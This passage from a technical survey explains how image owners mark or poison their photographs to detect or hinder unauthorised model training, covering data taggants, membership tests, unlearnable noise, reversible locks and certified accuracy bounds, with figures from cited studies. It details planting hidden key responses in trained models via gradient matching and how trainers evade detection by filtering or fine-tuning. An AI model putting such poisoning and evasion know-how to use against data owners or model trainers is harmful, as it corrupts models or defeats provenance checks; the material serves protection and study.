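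This test needs the model's weights, which few companies publish. Without them, the owner can check whether the model has a lower loss on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but this check worked only when at least 20% of the training data carried the mark. Alternatively, the owner can train a copy of the model on its answers (distillation) and test the copy's weights. With 2% of the data marked, testing the copy gave a p-value just below 0.001. Distillation takes a great many queries, and the model has to return a probability for every class.

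### Secret keys for a model behind an interface

Data taggants, a method from Bouaziz and colleagues, need only ten queries. The data owner first creates secret keys, each pairing an image of random noise with a randomly chosen label, such as a square of coloured static with the label "teapot". A model trained on the marked data should label the static "teapot", while other models should do so only by chance.

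The owner leaves the key pictures out of the released data and alters some ordinary pictures of teapots, using the gradient matching that Fowl and colleagues used to spoil models. The program adjusts the noise on the teapots until their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the key. A model trained on the teapots then learns the key as well. Since the key pictures are static, which has no correct label, the model makes no new mistakes on real photographs. Keys based on real test pictures succeeded 27.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for static keys.

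For the test, the owner submits the ten key pictures and asks for the model's ten most likely labels for each. With 1,000 classes, an innocent model includes the secret label with a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution:

| Keys answered correctly, out of 10 | Probability for an innocent model |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.6% |
| At least 2 | 0.4% |
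| At least 3 | 0.01% |
| At least 9 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

This calculation holds for any model not trained on the marked data, because the owner drew the labels at random. Bouaziz and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 0.4% for at least two successes.

They marked 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 pictures, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Four vision transformers trained on the data answered 8.75 of the ten keys correctly on average, and the test detected all four. Clean accuracy was 64.2% with and without the marks. The changes are larger than those of radioactive data, which are about ten levels per value, and some pictures show a faint pattern like film grain. The method failed when only 0.01% of the pictures were marked.

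The result also depends on how closely the surrogate matches the trainer's set-up. When the two used different data augmentation, the success rate fell from 87.5% to 32.5% or less. When a ResNet-18 computed the marks and the trainer used a small vision transformer, the model responded correctly to one key in ten. A model not trained on the marked data would do as well about one time in ten, so an owner could not accuse anyone on that evidence, although Bouaziz and colleagues describe the marks as robust even when the set-ups differ.

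### A hidden picture inside each picture

Jang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Bias*, started from the accidental shortcuts that networks learn. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and showed it artificial pictures of the sea without ships. It labelled 56% of the pictures as ships because it had learned the background along with the object.

The Undercover Bias method adds a faint background on purpose. A network trained to hide one picture inside another conceals a small picture of clothing in each photograph. The kind of clothing depends on the photograph's subject, so all aeroplanes might get pullovers and all ships sandals. To test a model, the owner subtracts the originals from the marked pictures, adds the remaining patterns to a plain average image and has the model classify the results. With ten kinds of clothing, guessing would score 10%, and the owner accuses any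 model that scores above 20%. The owner needs to see only the model's top label.

Jang and colleagues marked half of the training data. On ImageNet, models trained on marked data classified 44% of the hidden patterns correctly, compared with 12% for models trained on clean data. The marked pictures had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.957, where 1 means identical. The network marked each CIFAR-10 picture in about a millisecond, over a hundred times faster than radioactive marking.

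Models that had already learned from clean ImageNet pictures lost 0.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 0.2 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the architecture. The accuracy of a DenseNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 fell from 71.8% to 68.3%, and that of a network for facial expressions fell from 68.9% to 64.6%. Losses of this size would matter to authorised users.

The 20% threshold is based on experiments with two datasets. In more than 300 training runs for each, every marked model scored more than twice the level of guessing, and no clean model did. Jang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate at less than three in ten million, but they assume that clean models' scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the observed range. Without that assumption, 300 clean runs with no false positives show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The owner could get a real guarantee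 by pairing clothes with classes at random and comparing the model's score under the secret pairing with its scores under all the others.

### Membership tests on marked photographs

A membership test is used to determine whether a picture was in a model's training data. Models usually have a lower loss on pictures they trained on, so the simplest test checks for a low loss. Bouaziz and colleagues object that a low loss doesn't prove the model trained on the picture, since the picture may simply be easy.

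Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Catch Me if You Can*, measured how serious this problem is. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-100 and set the threshold low enough to catch every user whose pictures were in the training data. With unaltered pictures, the test also accused 56% of the innocent cases. Their tool, MembershipTracker, reduces this number in three steps:

1. It blends each picture with a secret pattern of random coloured stripes, at 70% picture and 30% stripes. A network cannot predict such a picture from the others, so it has to memorise it. False positives fall to 24%.
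2. It adds Perlin noise with a budget of 8/255, which makes the original content less useful to the network. False positives fall to 8%.
3. It averages the loss over all of a user's pictures, 25 in this case, instead of testing them one by one. A few innocent pictures may have a low loss by chance, but 25 together almost never do. False positives fall to zero.

The owner chooses the threshold by marking other people's photographs with different random stripes and recording the model's average loss on each set. The method needs no surrogate and no knowledge of the trainer's model.

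On the full ImageNet, 1,000 users each marked 125 pictures, which is less than 0.01% of the data per user but almost 10% in total. The test detected every user's marks without a false positive on a ResNet-50 and on a transformer, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. With 63 pictures per user the test still made no errors, but with 32 it became less reliable. Accuracy falls further as more users take part. On CIFAR-100 the loss was 0.4 points with one user, 1.4 with 100 and 8.9 with 500, who together had marked half of the data.

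The stripes far exceed the usual budget. A 30% blend can change a pixel value by up to 76 brightness levels, and Chen and Pattabiraman acknowledge that people can see the marks on close inspection. The study also provides only limited evidence on whether Perlin noise can spoil models. The pictures had correct labels and the Perlin noise stayed within 8/255, but the accuracy figures include the effect of the stripes, and each picture had its own noise instead of a pattern for its class.

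### Marks that reappear in generated images

An image-generating model has no list of classes to test, so the owner can only look for the mark in its output. Diffusion models, the most common image generators, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Ordinary invisible watermarks tend to disappear when such a model learns from watermarked pictures, because the model reproduces what the pictures show but not their faint pixel patterns.

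*HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes what the picture shows. It passes a photograph through a diffusion model and adds a small shift at the model's innermost layer, which represents general properties of the image. In a portrait, the person may look slightly older or wear slightly different make-up. The shift encodes an eight-bit secret and is the same for every picture with that secret, so a model that trains on the pictures learns the shift as part of their general look. A separate decoder network checks new images for the shift.

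In the main experiment, a face generator was trained further on 10,000 portraits, all of them marked. HMARK's decoder then distinguished this generator's images from the original generator's with 98.6% accuracy and recovered 95% of the secret bits. A decoder could detect an older watermark, Recipe, in 99% of the marked portraits, but it did no better than guessing on the further-trained generator's output. HMARK still worked with only 1,000 marked portraits. The average structural similarity between marked and original portraits was 0.97.

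The more demanding comparison used a generator trained on the same portraits without marks. The decoder wrongly found a mark in 6% of that generator's images. An owner can generate hundreds of images, so the difference between 6% and nearly 100% would be obvious. But the 6% comes from one generator, and the decoder might make this mistake more often on images from another generator trained without marks, if its style were unusual. The decoder also got only 30% of the bits right on the unmarked images, where random guessing would give 50%. It may tend to output certain bits for ordinary faces, in which case an owner whose secret resembled those bits would see false matches.

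HMARK's evidence comes from a generator that works directly on pixels. Li and colleagues say that latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed version of the image, may require additional training. *SERUM* (2026) covers such models, but it marks a generator's output, so it protects the generator's owner rather than a photographer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its test detected between 52% and 97% of images from models trained on marked output.

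Marks in text can also carry over to a model's output. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, then look for those pairs in what a language model writes. The test has a provable limit on false positives and works even when marked text makes up less than 5% of the data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset).

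### How the methods compare

The first four rows of the table are for ImageNet and the last is for portraits.

| Method | Share marked | Size of the change | Detection | False positives | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | 1% | about 2 levels per value | p = 10⁻⁴ on a ResNet-18 | provable, given the weights | within 0.1 points |
| Data taggants | 0.1% | up to 16 levels | 4 of 4 models | provable, 0.4% | unchanged |
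| Undercover Bias | 50% | similarity 0.957 | all models | none in over 300 runs (smaller datasets) | −0.3 points |
| MembershipTracker | under 0.01% per user | 30% stripes plus 8 levels of noise | all users | none measured | less than 1 point lower |
| HMARK | 100% | similarity 0.97 | 98.6% of images classified correctly | 6% of images | does not apply |

Data taggants offer the best combination of a small share of altered data, a provable test and easy access to the model, if the owner can guess the trainer's set-up. MembershipTracker suits a single person better because it needs only a few dozen pictures and no surrogate model, but its changes to the pictures are visible.

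### What a positive result proves

A p-value of 10⁻⁴ means that one innocent model in 10,000 would give a result at least this strong, not that the trainer has a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent. An owner who tests 1,000 innocent models with a false-positive rate of 0.4% should expect to accuse four of them, so testing many models requires a stricter threshold.

The guarantee also depends on the owner having chosen the secret keys before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise, the owner could run thousands of random pictures through the model, note its labels and present ten of them as keys. A court would want proof of the date, such as a copy of the keys that the owner deposited with a third party before releasing the data.

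Tests without random secrets can wrongly flag models that never trained on the marked data. Bouaziz and colleagues tried data isotopes, an earlier method that adds a pattern to one class and checks whether the pattern raises that class's probability. It detected 53% of the models trained on marked data but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. Chen and Pattabiraman found more than 30% false positives where the original study had reported none, because that study had used different procedures to test patterns the model had trained on and patterns it had not. They also describe a simple safeguard, proposed by other researchers, in which the owner makes two altered copies of each picture, publishes one at random and keeps the other. A model that has not trained on the published copies should favour them only half the time. However, the owner has to mark 1% to 10% of the dataset.

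Even a sound test can show only that information from the marked data reached the model, not who copied the data or whether they had permission. Since radioactive marks survive distillation, a model trained on another model's answers could test positive even if its developer never had the marked images. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a different architecture or training recipe can hide the mark.

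### Filtering and fine-tuning

A trainer who suspects marks can try to find and delete the marked pictures. Bouaziz and colleagues tested their own marks against three standard filters for poisoned data. The first flagged 7.7% of all pictures and 6.9% of the marked ones, the second 51.2% and 48.7%, and the third 10.8% and 12.7%. A trainer would have done about as well by deleting pictures at random. But some marked pictures formed clusters in the network's features, so a patient person could look for them by eye.

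MembershipTracker's stripes are easier to find. The best general-purpose detector ranked a marked picture as more unusual than a clean one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Halving the noise and weakening the stripes reduced this to 63%. A detector trained on striped pictures found them very reliably, but its score fell to 66% when users had blended in other pictures instead of stripes. Radioactive data has a similar weakness. Sablayrolles and colleagues expect a trainer who analysed the features to find the secret direction, and they claim resistance only to trainers who are not looking for marks.

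Deleting part of the data at random does little to help the trainer avoid detection. With data taggants, the model still answered 72.5% of the keys correctly after the trainer dropped a fifth of the owner's pictures and added 500 new classes. With MembershipTracker, training on only half of each user's 50 pictures raised the false-positive rate from zero to 0.3%.

Fine-tuning on clean pictures is more effective. Chen and Pattabiraman gave the trainer a clean set a tenth of the size of the training data. When one user had marked pictures, fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by 2.9 points and raised false positives to only 0.5%. When 25 users had marked pictures, accuracy fell by 2.1 points and false positives rose to 21%, which makes the test useless as evidence. This is discouraging for owners, since a popular tool would have many more than 25 users in the same dataset.

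### Access and consequences

All these tests require some access to the suspect model. An online service can choose to show only one label, which rules out the taggant test as designed but not Undercover Bias. MembershipTracker also worked, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%, when the only information available was whether the top label was right. A service could also reject pictures of pure static, which no ordinary customer would submit. The greatest obstacle is a model that outsiders cannot query at all. If the company that copied the woman's portrait uses its model only on its own security footage, she can't test it.

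She also needs a way to act on a positive result. Li and colleagues point to lawsuits such as Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which proof of training on particular pictures can matter a great deal. Unlike a picture agency, a private person usually cannot afford such a case, and in some places the training may be legal anyway.

A trainer who weighs the risk will multiply the chances that an owner can query the model, detect the marks and enforce a claim. If owners can query one suspect model in four and enforce a claim in half of the cases they detect, even a perfect test leads to a penalty only one time in eight. The penalty would then have to be more than eight times the value of the data to make copying unprofitable. Better marks cannot raise the one-in-eight chance, but a legal right to inspect models could. An owner who wants to deter trainers should also announce the marking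 and keep only the keys secret.

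## How accuracy changes with the budget and the protected share

Data taggants were detectable when only 0.1% of ImageNet carried them, but lowering clean accuracy requires changing far more of the data. The drop in accuracy depends on the budget and the protected share, which is the fraction of the trainer's data that carries the change. If every picture carries suitable noise, a budget of four brightness levels can ruin a model's accuracy. But if a tenth of the pictures are clean, most methods leave a model with at least 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even at a budget of eight levels.

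### Accuracy at different budgets

A fair test of the budget varies ε and keeps the method, data and training procedure the same. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 100 classes of ImageNet, where guessing would score 1%. Their method uses a ResNet-18 surrogate to compute one noise pattern per class, chosen to maximise the surrogate's confidence in its predictions. They altered every training picture and trained five kinds of network for 100 epochs with random flips and crops.

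| Budget | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV2 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 71.39% | 65.09% | 76.80% | 77.13% | 73.50% |
| 4/255 | 8.96% | 2.06% | 6.67% | 8.50% | 7.46% |
| 8/255 | 5.46% | 2.64% | 1.28% | 3.00% | 6.46% |
| 16/255 | 2.03% | 1.30% | 1.16% | 1.52% | 1.98% |

The first four levels lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 62 points, and the next twelve lowered it by only seven more. On CIFAR-10, the same method reduced a ResNet-18 to 10.26% at 4/255, which is no better than guessing. Error-minimising noise also seems to lose little effectiveness at the smaller budget. Wang and colleagues measured 16.51% accuracy with it at 4/255, and Huang and colleagues measured 16.42% with their class-wise version at 8/255, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

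The steep part of the curve therefore lies below 4/255 for these methods, though its exact position depends on the pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that autoregressive noise was already effective at a typical change of about two levels per value, while a random pattern for each class had no effect at that size. The shortcut explanation predicts a sudden drop followed by a plateau, because once the network relies on the noise, making it stronger can reduce accuracy only a little further.

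Some methods lower accuracy by using changes well above the usual budget. The class-wise blur of *CUDA* changes each value by about 22 levels on average. When Liu and colleagues clipped these changes to 8 levels, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 24.74% to 87.45%. Clipping also distorts the blur, so the smaller size of the changes may not be the only reason the protection failed.

A protector who alters every picture gains little from raising the budget above 4/255 if the trainer uses the pictures as they are. A larger budget mainly helps against trainers who process the pictures first or mix them with clean ones.

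### The visible cost

Researchers usually report the damage to a picture with one of two scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures the overall size of the change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

where MSE is the average squared change per value. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher score means a smaller change. If every value moves by the full 8 levels, the MSE is (8/255)² and the PSNR is 30.1 dB, so noise within that budget cannot score lower. Each doubling of the budget lowers this minimum by 6 dB. It is 36.1 dB at 4/255, 24.0 dB at 16/255 and 20.2 dB at 25/255.

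PSNR ignores where in the picture the changes are. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the original x and the altered picture y in small windows and averages the results:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two pictures, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in plain areas. Identical pictures score 1. If the noise moves every value up or down by 8 levels, independently of the picture, and c₂ has its usual value of 0.0009, SSIM is about 0.99 in a window of foliage where the values have a standard deviation of 64 levels, and about 0.48 in a window of plain wall. By this measure, the same noise is much more noticeable in a portrait taken against a wall than in one taken in front of a hedge.

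| Perturbation | Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Measured PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 41.3 dB | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 35.5 dB | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 30.7 dB | – |
| PIL, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 30.2 dB | 0.95 |
| NTGA, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 30.2 dB | 0.98 |
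| Class-wise blur, CIFAR-10 | no fixed limit | – | 18.8 dB | 0.80 |

PIL and NTGA change almost every pixel by nearly the full budget, ε. The noise of Wang and colleagues typically changes a pixel by only about half of ε, because they compute noise for each picture and then average it over the class. Their pictures at 16/255 score slightly better than PIL's at 8/255, so noise with the same ε can be much more visible with one method than with another.

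Liu and colleagues treat a PSNR above 30 dB and an SSIM above 0.95 as signs of a high-quality picture, and noise that uses all of the usual 8/255 budget only just meets that standard. Wang and colleagues preferred 4/255 because they looked at examples and concluded that 8/255 does not guarantee invisibility. Neither a score nor a few sample pictures can replace a test with viewers, but the accuracy figures clearly favour 4/255 when the whole dataset carries the noise. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raises PSNR by nearly 6 dB and the unauthorised model's accuracy by about three points on average.

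### Mixing protected and clean pictures

Few protectors control all the data a trainer uses. Suppose a trainer has 40,000 protected pictures and 10,000 clean ones. The trainer could always delete the protected pictures and train on the clean ones alone, so the resulting accuracy is the proper baseline. If a model trained on the mixture scores lower, the protected pictures have harmed it. If it scores the same, they have contributed nothing, and if it scores higher, the trainer has learned something from them despite the noise.

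Liu and colleagues consider protection successful if the protected data contribute nothing to the model's accuracy. Many other researchers aim for the lowest possible accuracy, and the two aims can favour different methods. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with protected shares from 10% to 90%, using eight kinds of noise at their usual strengths. The baseline is the average accuracy of five training runs on the clean part alone. The table includes six of the eight kinds, the last from *Self-Ensemble Protection* (2022). That method computes noise that fools several versions of one surrogate, saved at different stages of its training.

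| Protected share | Clean part alone | Error-minimising | Patches | PIL | Autoregressive | Error-maximising, targeted | Self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| 30% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 88.8% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 86.9% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 85.8% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
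| 80% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 82.3% | 85.0% | 83.9% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 70.1% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| 100% | – | 24.8% | 23.9% | 12.9% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 8.9% |

Up to a protected share of 90%, the mixtures lose accuracy no faster than the baseline does. The decline therefore comes from having fewer clean pictures, and it would be much the same without the protected ones. Accuracy collapses between 90% and 100%. With error-minimising noise, it falls from 70% when 5,000 clean pictures remain to 25% when none do.

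The columns differ most when 90% of the pictures are protected. Adding 45,000 pictures with error-minimising noise to 5,000 clean ones barely improved accuracy, whereas adding the same number with targeted error-maximising noise raised it by ten points, about as much as another 5,000 clean pictures would have. Self-ensemble noise lowered accuracy the most when every picture carried it, but it also allowed the largest gain once a few clean pictures were available.

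This reversal is plausible because error-maximising noise teaches a network to link real features to the wrong labels, and clean pictures in the training set can correct those links. A protector who expects the trainer to have some clean data should therefore prefer error-minimising noise, even though it is not the strongest method when the whole dataset is protected.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the five baseline runs at a 50% share ranged from 81.9% to 88.6%. The baseline models also trained for fewer steps, since an epoch is shorter when there are fewer pictures. When Liu and colleagues repeated 20,000 clean pictures to fill the dataset, accuracy was 88.56%, compared with an average of 85.2% without repetition. Longer training may therefore explain a mixture's lead of two or three points. The gap between 70% and 80% accuracy at the largest share must have another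 cause, since all the mixtures trained for the same length of time.

### Why clean pictures keep their value

Liu and colleagues explain these results with the gradients that the two kinds of picture produce. Let α be the protected share, g_c the average gradient of the loss on the clean pictures and g_u the average gradient on the protected ones. A training step with a small learning rate η changes the loss on the clean pictures by about

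−η · [ (1 − α) · ‖g_c‖² + α · (g_c · g_u) ]

Liu and colleagues assume that the two gradients are at right angles, so their dot product is zero and the second term disappears. The trainer then makes the same progress as on the clean pictures alone with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − α.

The formula also gives the condition for harm. The loss on the clean pictures rises only if the cosine of the angle between the gradients is below

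−(1 − α) · ‖g_c‖ / (α · ‖g_u‖)

If both gradients are equally long, this threshold is −0.11 at a share of 90% and −0.25 at 80%. At 50% it reaches −1, the lowest possible cosine. A protector with half the data or less can therefore raise the loss only if the protected pictures produce longer gradients than the clean ones. But shortcut noise produces short gradients, because a network quickly fits the pictures that contain it.

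The assumption that the two gradients are at right angles fails early in training. With autoregressive and targeted error-maximising noise, they point in nearly the same direction for the first few epochs, and these methods also gave the trainer some of the largest gains in the mixtures. Error-minimising noise has hardly any such period and gave almost no gain. The gradient measurements come from networks that never trained on a mixture, so they are at most suggestive of a link between early alignment and larger gains.

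### The share within a class

A protector may own only a small part of a dataset but all of one class. Liu and colleagues added noise only to the birds in CIFAR-10. A network trained on this data stayed accurate on the other nine classes, but its accuracy on clean pictures of birds was close to chance. Peng and Chen (2022) obtained the same result with birds in *Learnability Lock*. When they protected four classes at once, a ResNet-50 mislabelled nearly all the test pictures from those classes.

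The same thing happened in the WebFace experiment, where the 50 protected people were less than half a percent of the people in the dataset but all their training photographs carried noise. The woman with the portrait is in the same position if every picture of her that the company can find carries noise. If her friends post unaltered photographs under her name, her class becomes a mixture of noisy and clean images. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that her noise would then add little protection beyond reducing the number of usable photographs, although a class with only three or four clean portraits may still be hard to learn.

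### Attempts to harm a mixed model

Zhe and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, set out to lower accuracy when the trainer also has clean data. They think the protector's usual two-level problem fails here because its levels conflict. The trainer's clean pictures push the loss on clean data down, while the protector tries to push the same loss up. Their Parameter Matching Attack gives the protector a different target:

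1. The protector collects clean pictures similar to those the trainer is likely to have.
2. A "destination" model trains on these pictures together with the pictures to be protected, which get random wrong labels.
3. A second model trains on the same clean pictures together with the perturbed pictures, which keep their correct labels.
4. After each training step, a program adjusts the noise to bring the second model's parameters closer to those of the destination model.

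If the perturbation succeeds, a correctly labelled picture with noise does the same damage as a mislabelled one. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Accuracy was 94.2% with a full set of clean training pictures.

| Budget | 20% protected | 40% protected | 60% protected | 80% protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
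| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

Here the noise has almost no effect at a budget of 8/255, and accuracy is still falling as the budget reaches 25/255. At 25/255, with 80% of the training data protected, accuracy was 36.4% on CIFAR-100, down from 77.4%, and 37.3% on 100 ImageNet classes, down from 62.1%.

Zhe and Sakuma compare their mixtures with a model trained on a full clean dataset, which makes the harm look larger than it is. Their tests of seven earlier methods offer a better comparison. With a protected share of 80%, the ResNet-18 reached between 86.4% and 93.8% accuracy under these methods, although six of them also had a budget of 25/255. If those methods had little effect either way, a model trained on the clean part alone would have scored somewhere near that range, which would mean that parameter matching did real harm at the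 largest budget.

The noise noticeably degrades the images. A change of 25 levels is a tenth of the full brightness range, and noise that changed every pixel by that much would score 20.2 dB, not much better than the class-wise blur. Zhe and Sakuma describe such noise as imperceptible, which is hard to accept.

The method also needs a protected share of about 40%. Zhe and Sakuma defend this requirement by pointing out that a trainer would need a large amount of other data to bring the share below 40%, and could then do without the protected data entirely. This is a fair argument for the owner of a large, specialised collection, but it doesn't help someone whose pictures are among millions that a company has gathered from the web.

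Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report considerable harm at the usual 8/255. Their noise moves pictures from different classes closer together in the features of a ResNet-18, with the aim of raising the error that even the best possible classifier would make. They trained ResNet-18s on several versions of CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Clean accuracy |
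|---|---|
| All pictures, clean | 95.12% |
| Clean half alone | 91.16% |
| Clean half and half with error-minimising noise | 92.51% |
| Clean half and half with their noise | 69.68% |
| All pictures with their noise | 28.12% |

A trainer who added the protected half would lose 21 points of accuracy compared with one who ignored it. But on a fully protected dataset, this noise is weaker than error-minimising noise, which lowered accuracy to 20.50% in the same study. Zhang and colleagues also found a drop in accuracy at every protected share they tried on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

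This result contradicts the general claim by Liu and colleagues that unlearnable examples cannot interfere with learning from clean data, but they did not test this noise, and their formula allows for an exception. Pictures that look like several classes at once are hard to fit, so they may produce large gradients throughout training, which a protector with half of the data needs. However, error-maximising noise also makes pictures resemble other classes, and it caused no such harm at the same budget. A 21-point loss from 8 levels of noise is so far from the other results that it needs a second test, ideally one in which the trainer uses a different network from the one that supplied the features.

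A careful trainer can also easily notice the harm. With a clean test set, they could train once with the protected half and once without it, see accuracies of 69.68% and 91.16%, and discard the protected pictures. Zhe and Sakuma tried a similar check against their own method, training a separate model on each source's data and flagging the sources whose models did badly. This identified every protected source. They point out that the check takes extra computation and that the owner's pictures still go unused, as the owner wanted. Against such a trainer, harmful noise achieves no more than noise that makes the pictures contribute nothing to training. It is a stronger deterrent only against trainers who collect data without checking where each part came from.

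### Restoring the data for permitted users

The noise reduces model accuracy as much for a university or customer with permission to train as it does for unauthorised trainers. An owner could send permitted users the originals, but storing and delivering two versions of a large dataset is expensive. In a reversible scheme, the owner publishes one altered dataset and gives permitted users a key that removes the change.

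Peng and Chen's linear lock multiplies each pixel value by one number and adds another:

x′ = w · x + b

The values of w and b differ by position and class, and a program chooses them the same way as error-minimising noise. Each w stays within ε/2 of 1 and each b within ε/2 of 0, so with x between 0 and 1 the total change cannot exceed ε. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 with w = 1.01 and b = 3 levels becomes 124.2. A permitted user subtracts 3 and divides by 1.01 to get 120 back. For CIFAR-10, the key has 61,440 numbers. A second version replaces the formula with a small convolutional network for each class, which a permitted user can invert approximately in five rounds of calculation, and its key has about 30,000 numbers.

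Wang and colleagues simply add the class patterns to the pictures, so the set of patterns is the key, and a user restores the pictures by subtracting the patterns. For 100 classes of 256-by-256-pixel pictures, the key contains almost 20 million numbers. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the original, protected and restored pictures. Pets is a collection of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds.

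| Scheme | Dataset | Budget | Original | Protected | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear lock | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.60% | 12.38% | 90.66% |
| Linear lock | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 68.46% | 8.58% | 67.16% |
| Linear lock | ImageNet, 10 classes | 16/255 | 81.57% | 9.97% | 81.90% |
| Convolutional lock | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.02% | 16.60% | 91.95% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 94.49% | 10.50% | 94.43% |
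| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 100 classes | 4/255 | 71.39% | 8.96% | 69.72% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pets | 8/255 | 76.27% | 2.70% | 73.36% |

Permitted users lose at most three points of accuracy, and in some runs they lose nothing measurable. The locks lose a little information because pixel values are clipped at black and white and, in the convolutional version, because the inversion is approximate. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss in their method to a watermark that stays in the pictures after the noise is removed. An older reversible scheme, GEAA, did worse in their ImageNet tests. Unauthorised trainers reached 40.68% accuracy, permitted users reached only 67.42%, and the scheme heavily damaged the pictures, with a PSNR of 9.2 dB.

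A key works only on the copy of the data it was made for. Peng and Chen made two locked versions of CIFAR-10 and tried to unlock each with the other's key. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached no more than 20% accuracy. An owner could therefore give each customer a separately locked copy, so a stolen key would unlock only one.

As with other class-wise noise, anyone with one released picture and its original can work out an additive pattern for the whole class. Peng and Chen point out that one such pair is not enough to break their locks. But for the linear lock, two pairs give two equations for the two unknowns at each position, and a handful of pairs should be enough to overcome rounding errors. The user has to know the class of every picture to apply the right part of the key, so a picture with a missing label stays locked.

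A permitted user who has restored the pictures can freely pass them on. Wang and colleagues address this risk with a watermark that hides a 64-bit message in each ImageNet picture. The owner reads the message with one decoder for pictures that still contain the noise and another for restored pictures. At 4/255, the decoders got only 0.16% and 0.22% of the bits wrong, even after JPEG compression. But all permitted users download the same files, so the owner can use the message to show whose pictures they are but not to identify who leaked them. To trace a leak, the owner would have to give each user a copy with a different message, and so would again have to deliver the dataset many times.

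## What can be proved about the accuracy a trainer can reach

Every accuracy reported so far applies only to the models and training methods tested. Another trainer may do better, so the protector needs an upper bound on the accuracy any trainer can reach, and a measured accuracy gives only a lower bound.

A trainer who has some clean data can reach a much higher accuracy than training on the protected data alone would give. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, and its clean accuracy was about 10%. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who made the reversible noise.) They then fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the original pictures, allowing only a small total change to its weights, and its accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

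No upper limit on accuracy can hold for every training algorithm, because a trainer could ignore the protected pictures and use a good classifier they already have. A proof of such a limit therefore has to restrict the models or algorithms it covers, and its value depends on whether real trainers use those models or algorithms.

### A ceiling for models near a surrogate

Wang and colleagues restrict the models. Nobody can calculate the best clean accuracy that any model trained on the protected data could reach, so they calculate a substitute, which they call certified learnability:

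1. Train a surrogate on the protected data.
2. Add random noise to all its weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and measure the clean accuracy of the resulting model. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Sort the 1,000 accuracies and read off a high percentile.

The technique is called randomised smoothing. Researchers first used it to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's prediction, and Wang and colleagues apply it to the weights instead. Their theorem describes what happens if the noise is centred on a different set of weights, at a distance of at most r from the surrogate's. Suppose a share q̄ of the noisy models around the surrogate have an accuracy of t or less. Then at least a share q of the noisy models around the new centre also have an accuracy of t or less, where

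q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula works because moving the centre of a normal distribution by r can change the probability of any event by only a limited amount, namely r/σ on the scale of Φ⁻¹.

With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and r = 1, Φ⁻¹(q) is 1.28. Adding r/σ = 1.25 gives 2.53, and Φ(2.53) is 0.994. So if 99.4% of the noisy models around the surrogate have an accuracy of 13% or less, at least 90% of those around any centre within a distance of 1 from the surrogate do too. With a margin for sampling error, the estimate of the 99.4th percentile from 1,000 models is one of the two highest accuracies. When r is above about 1.3σ, 1,000 models are too few for the method to give a result.

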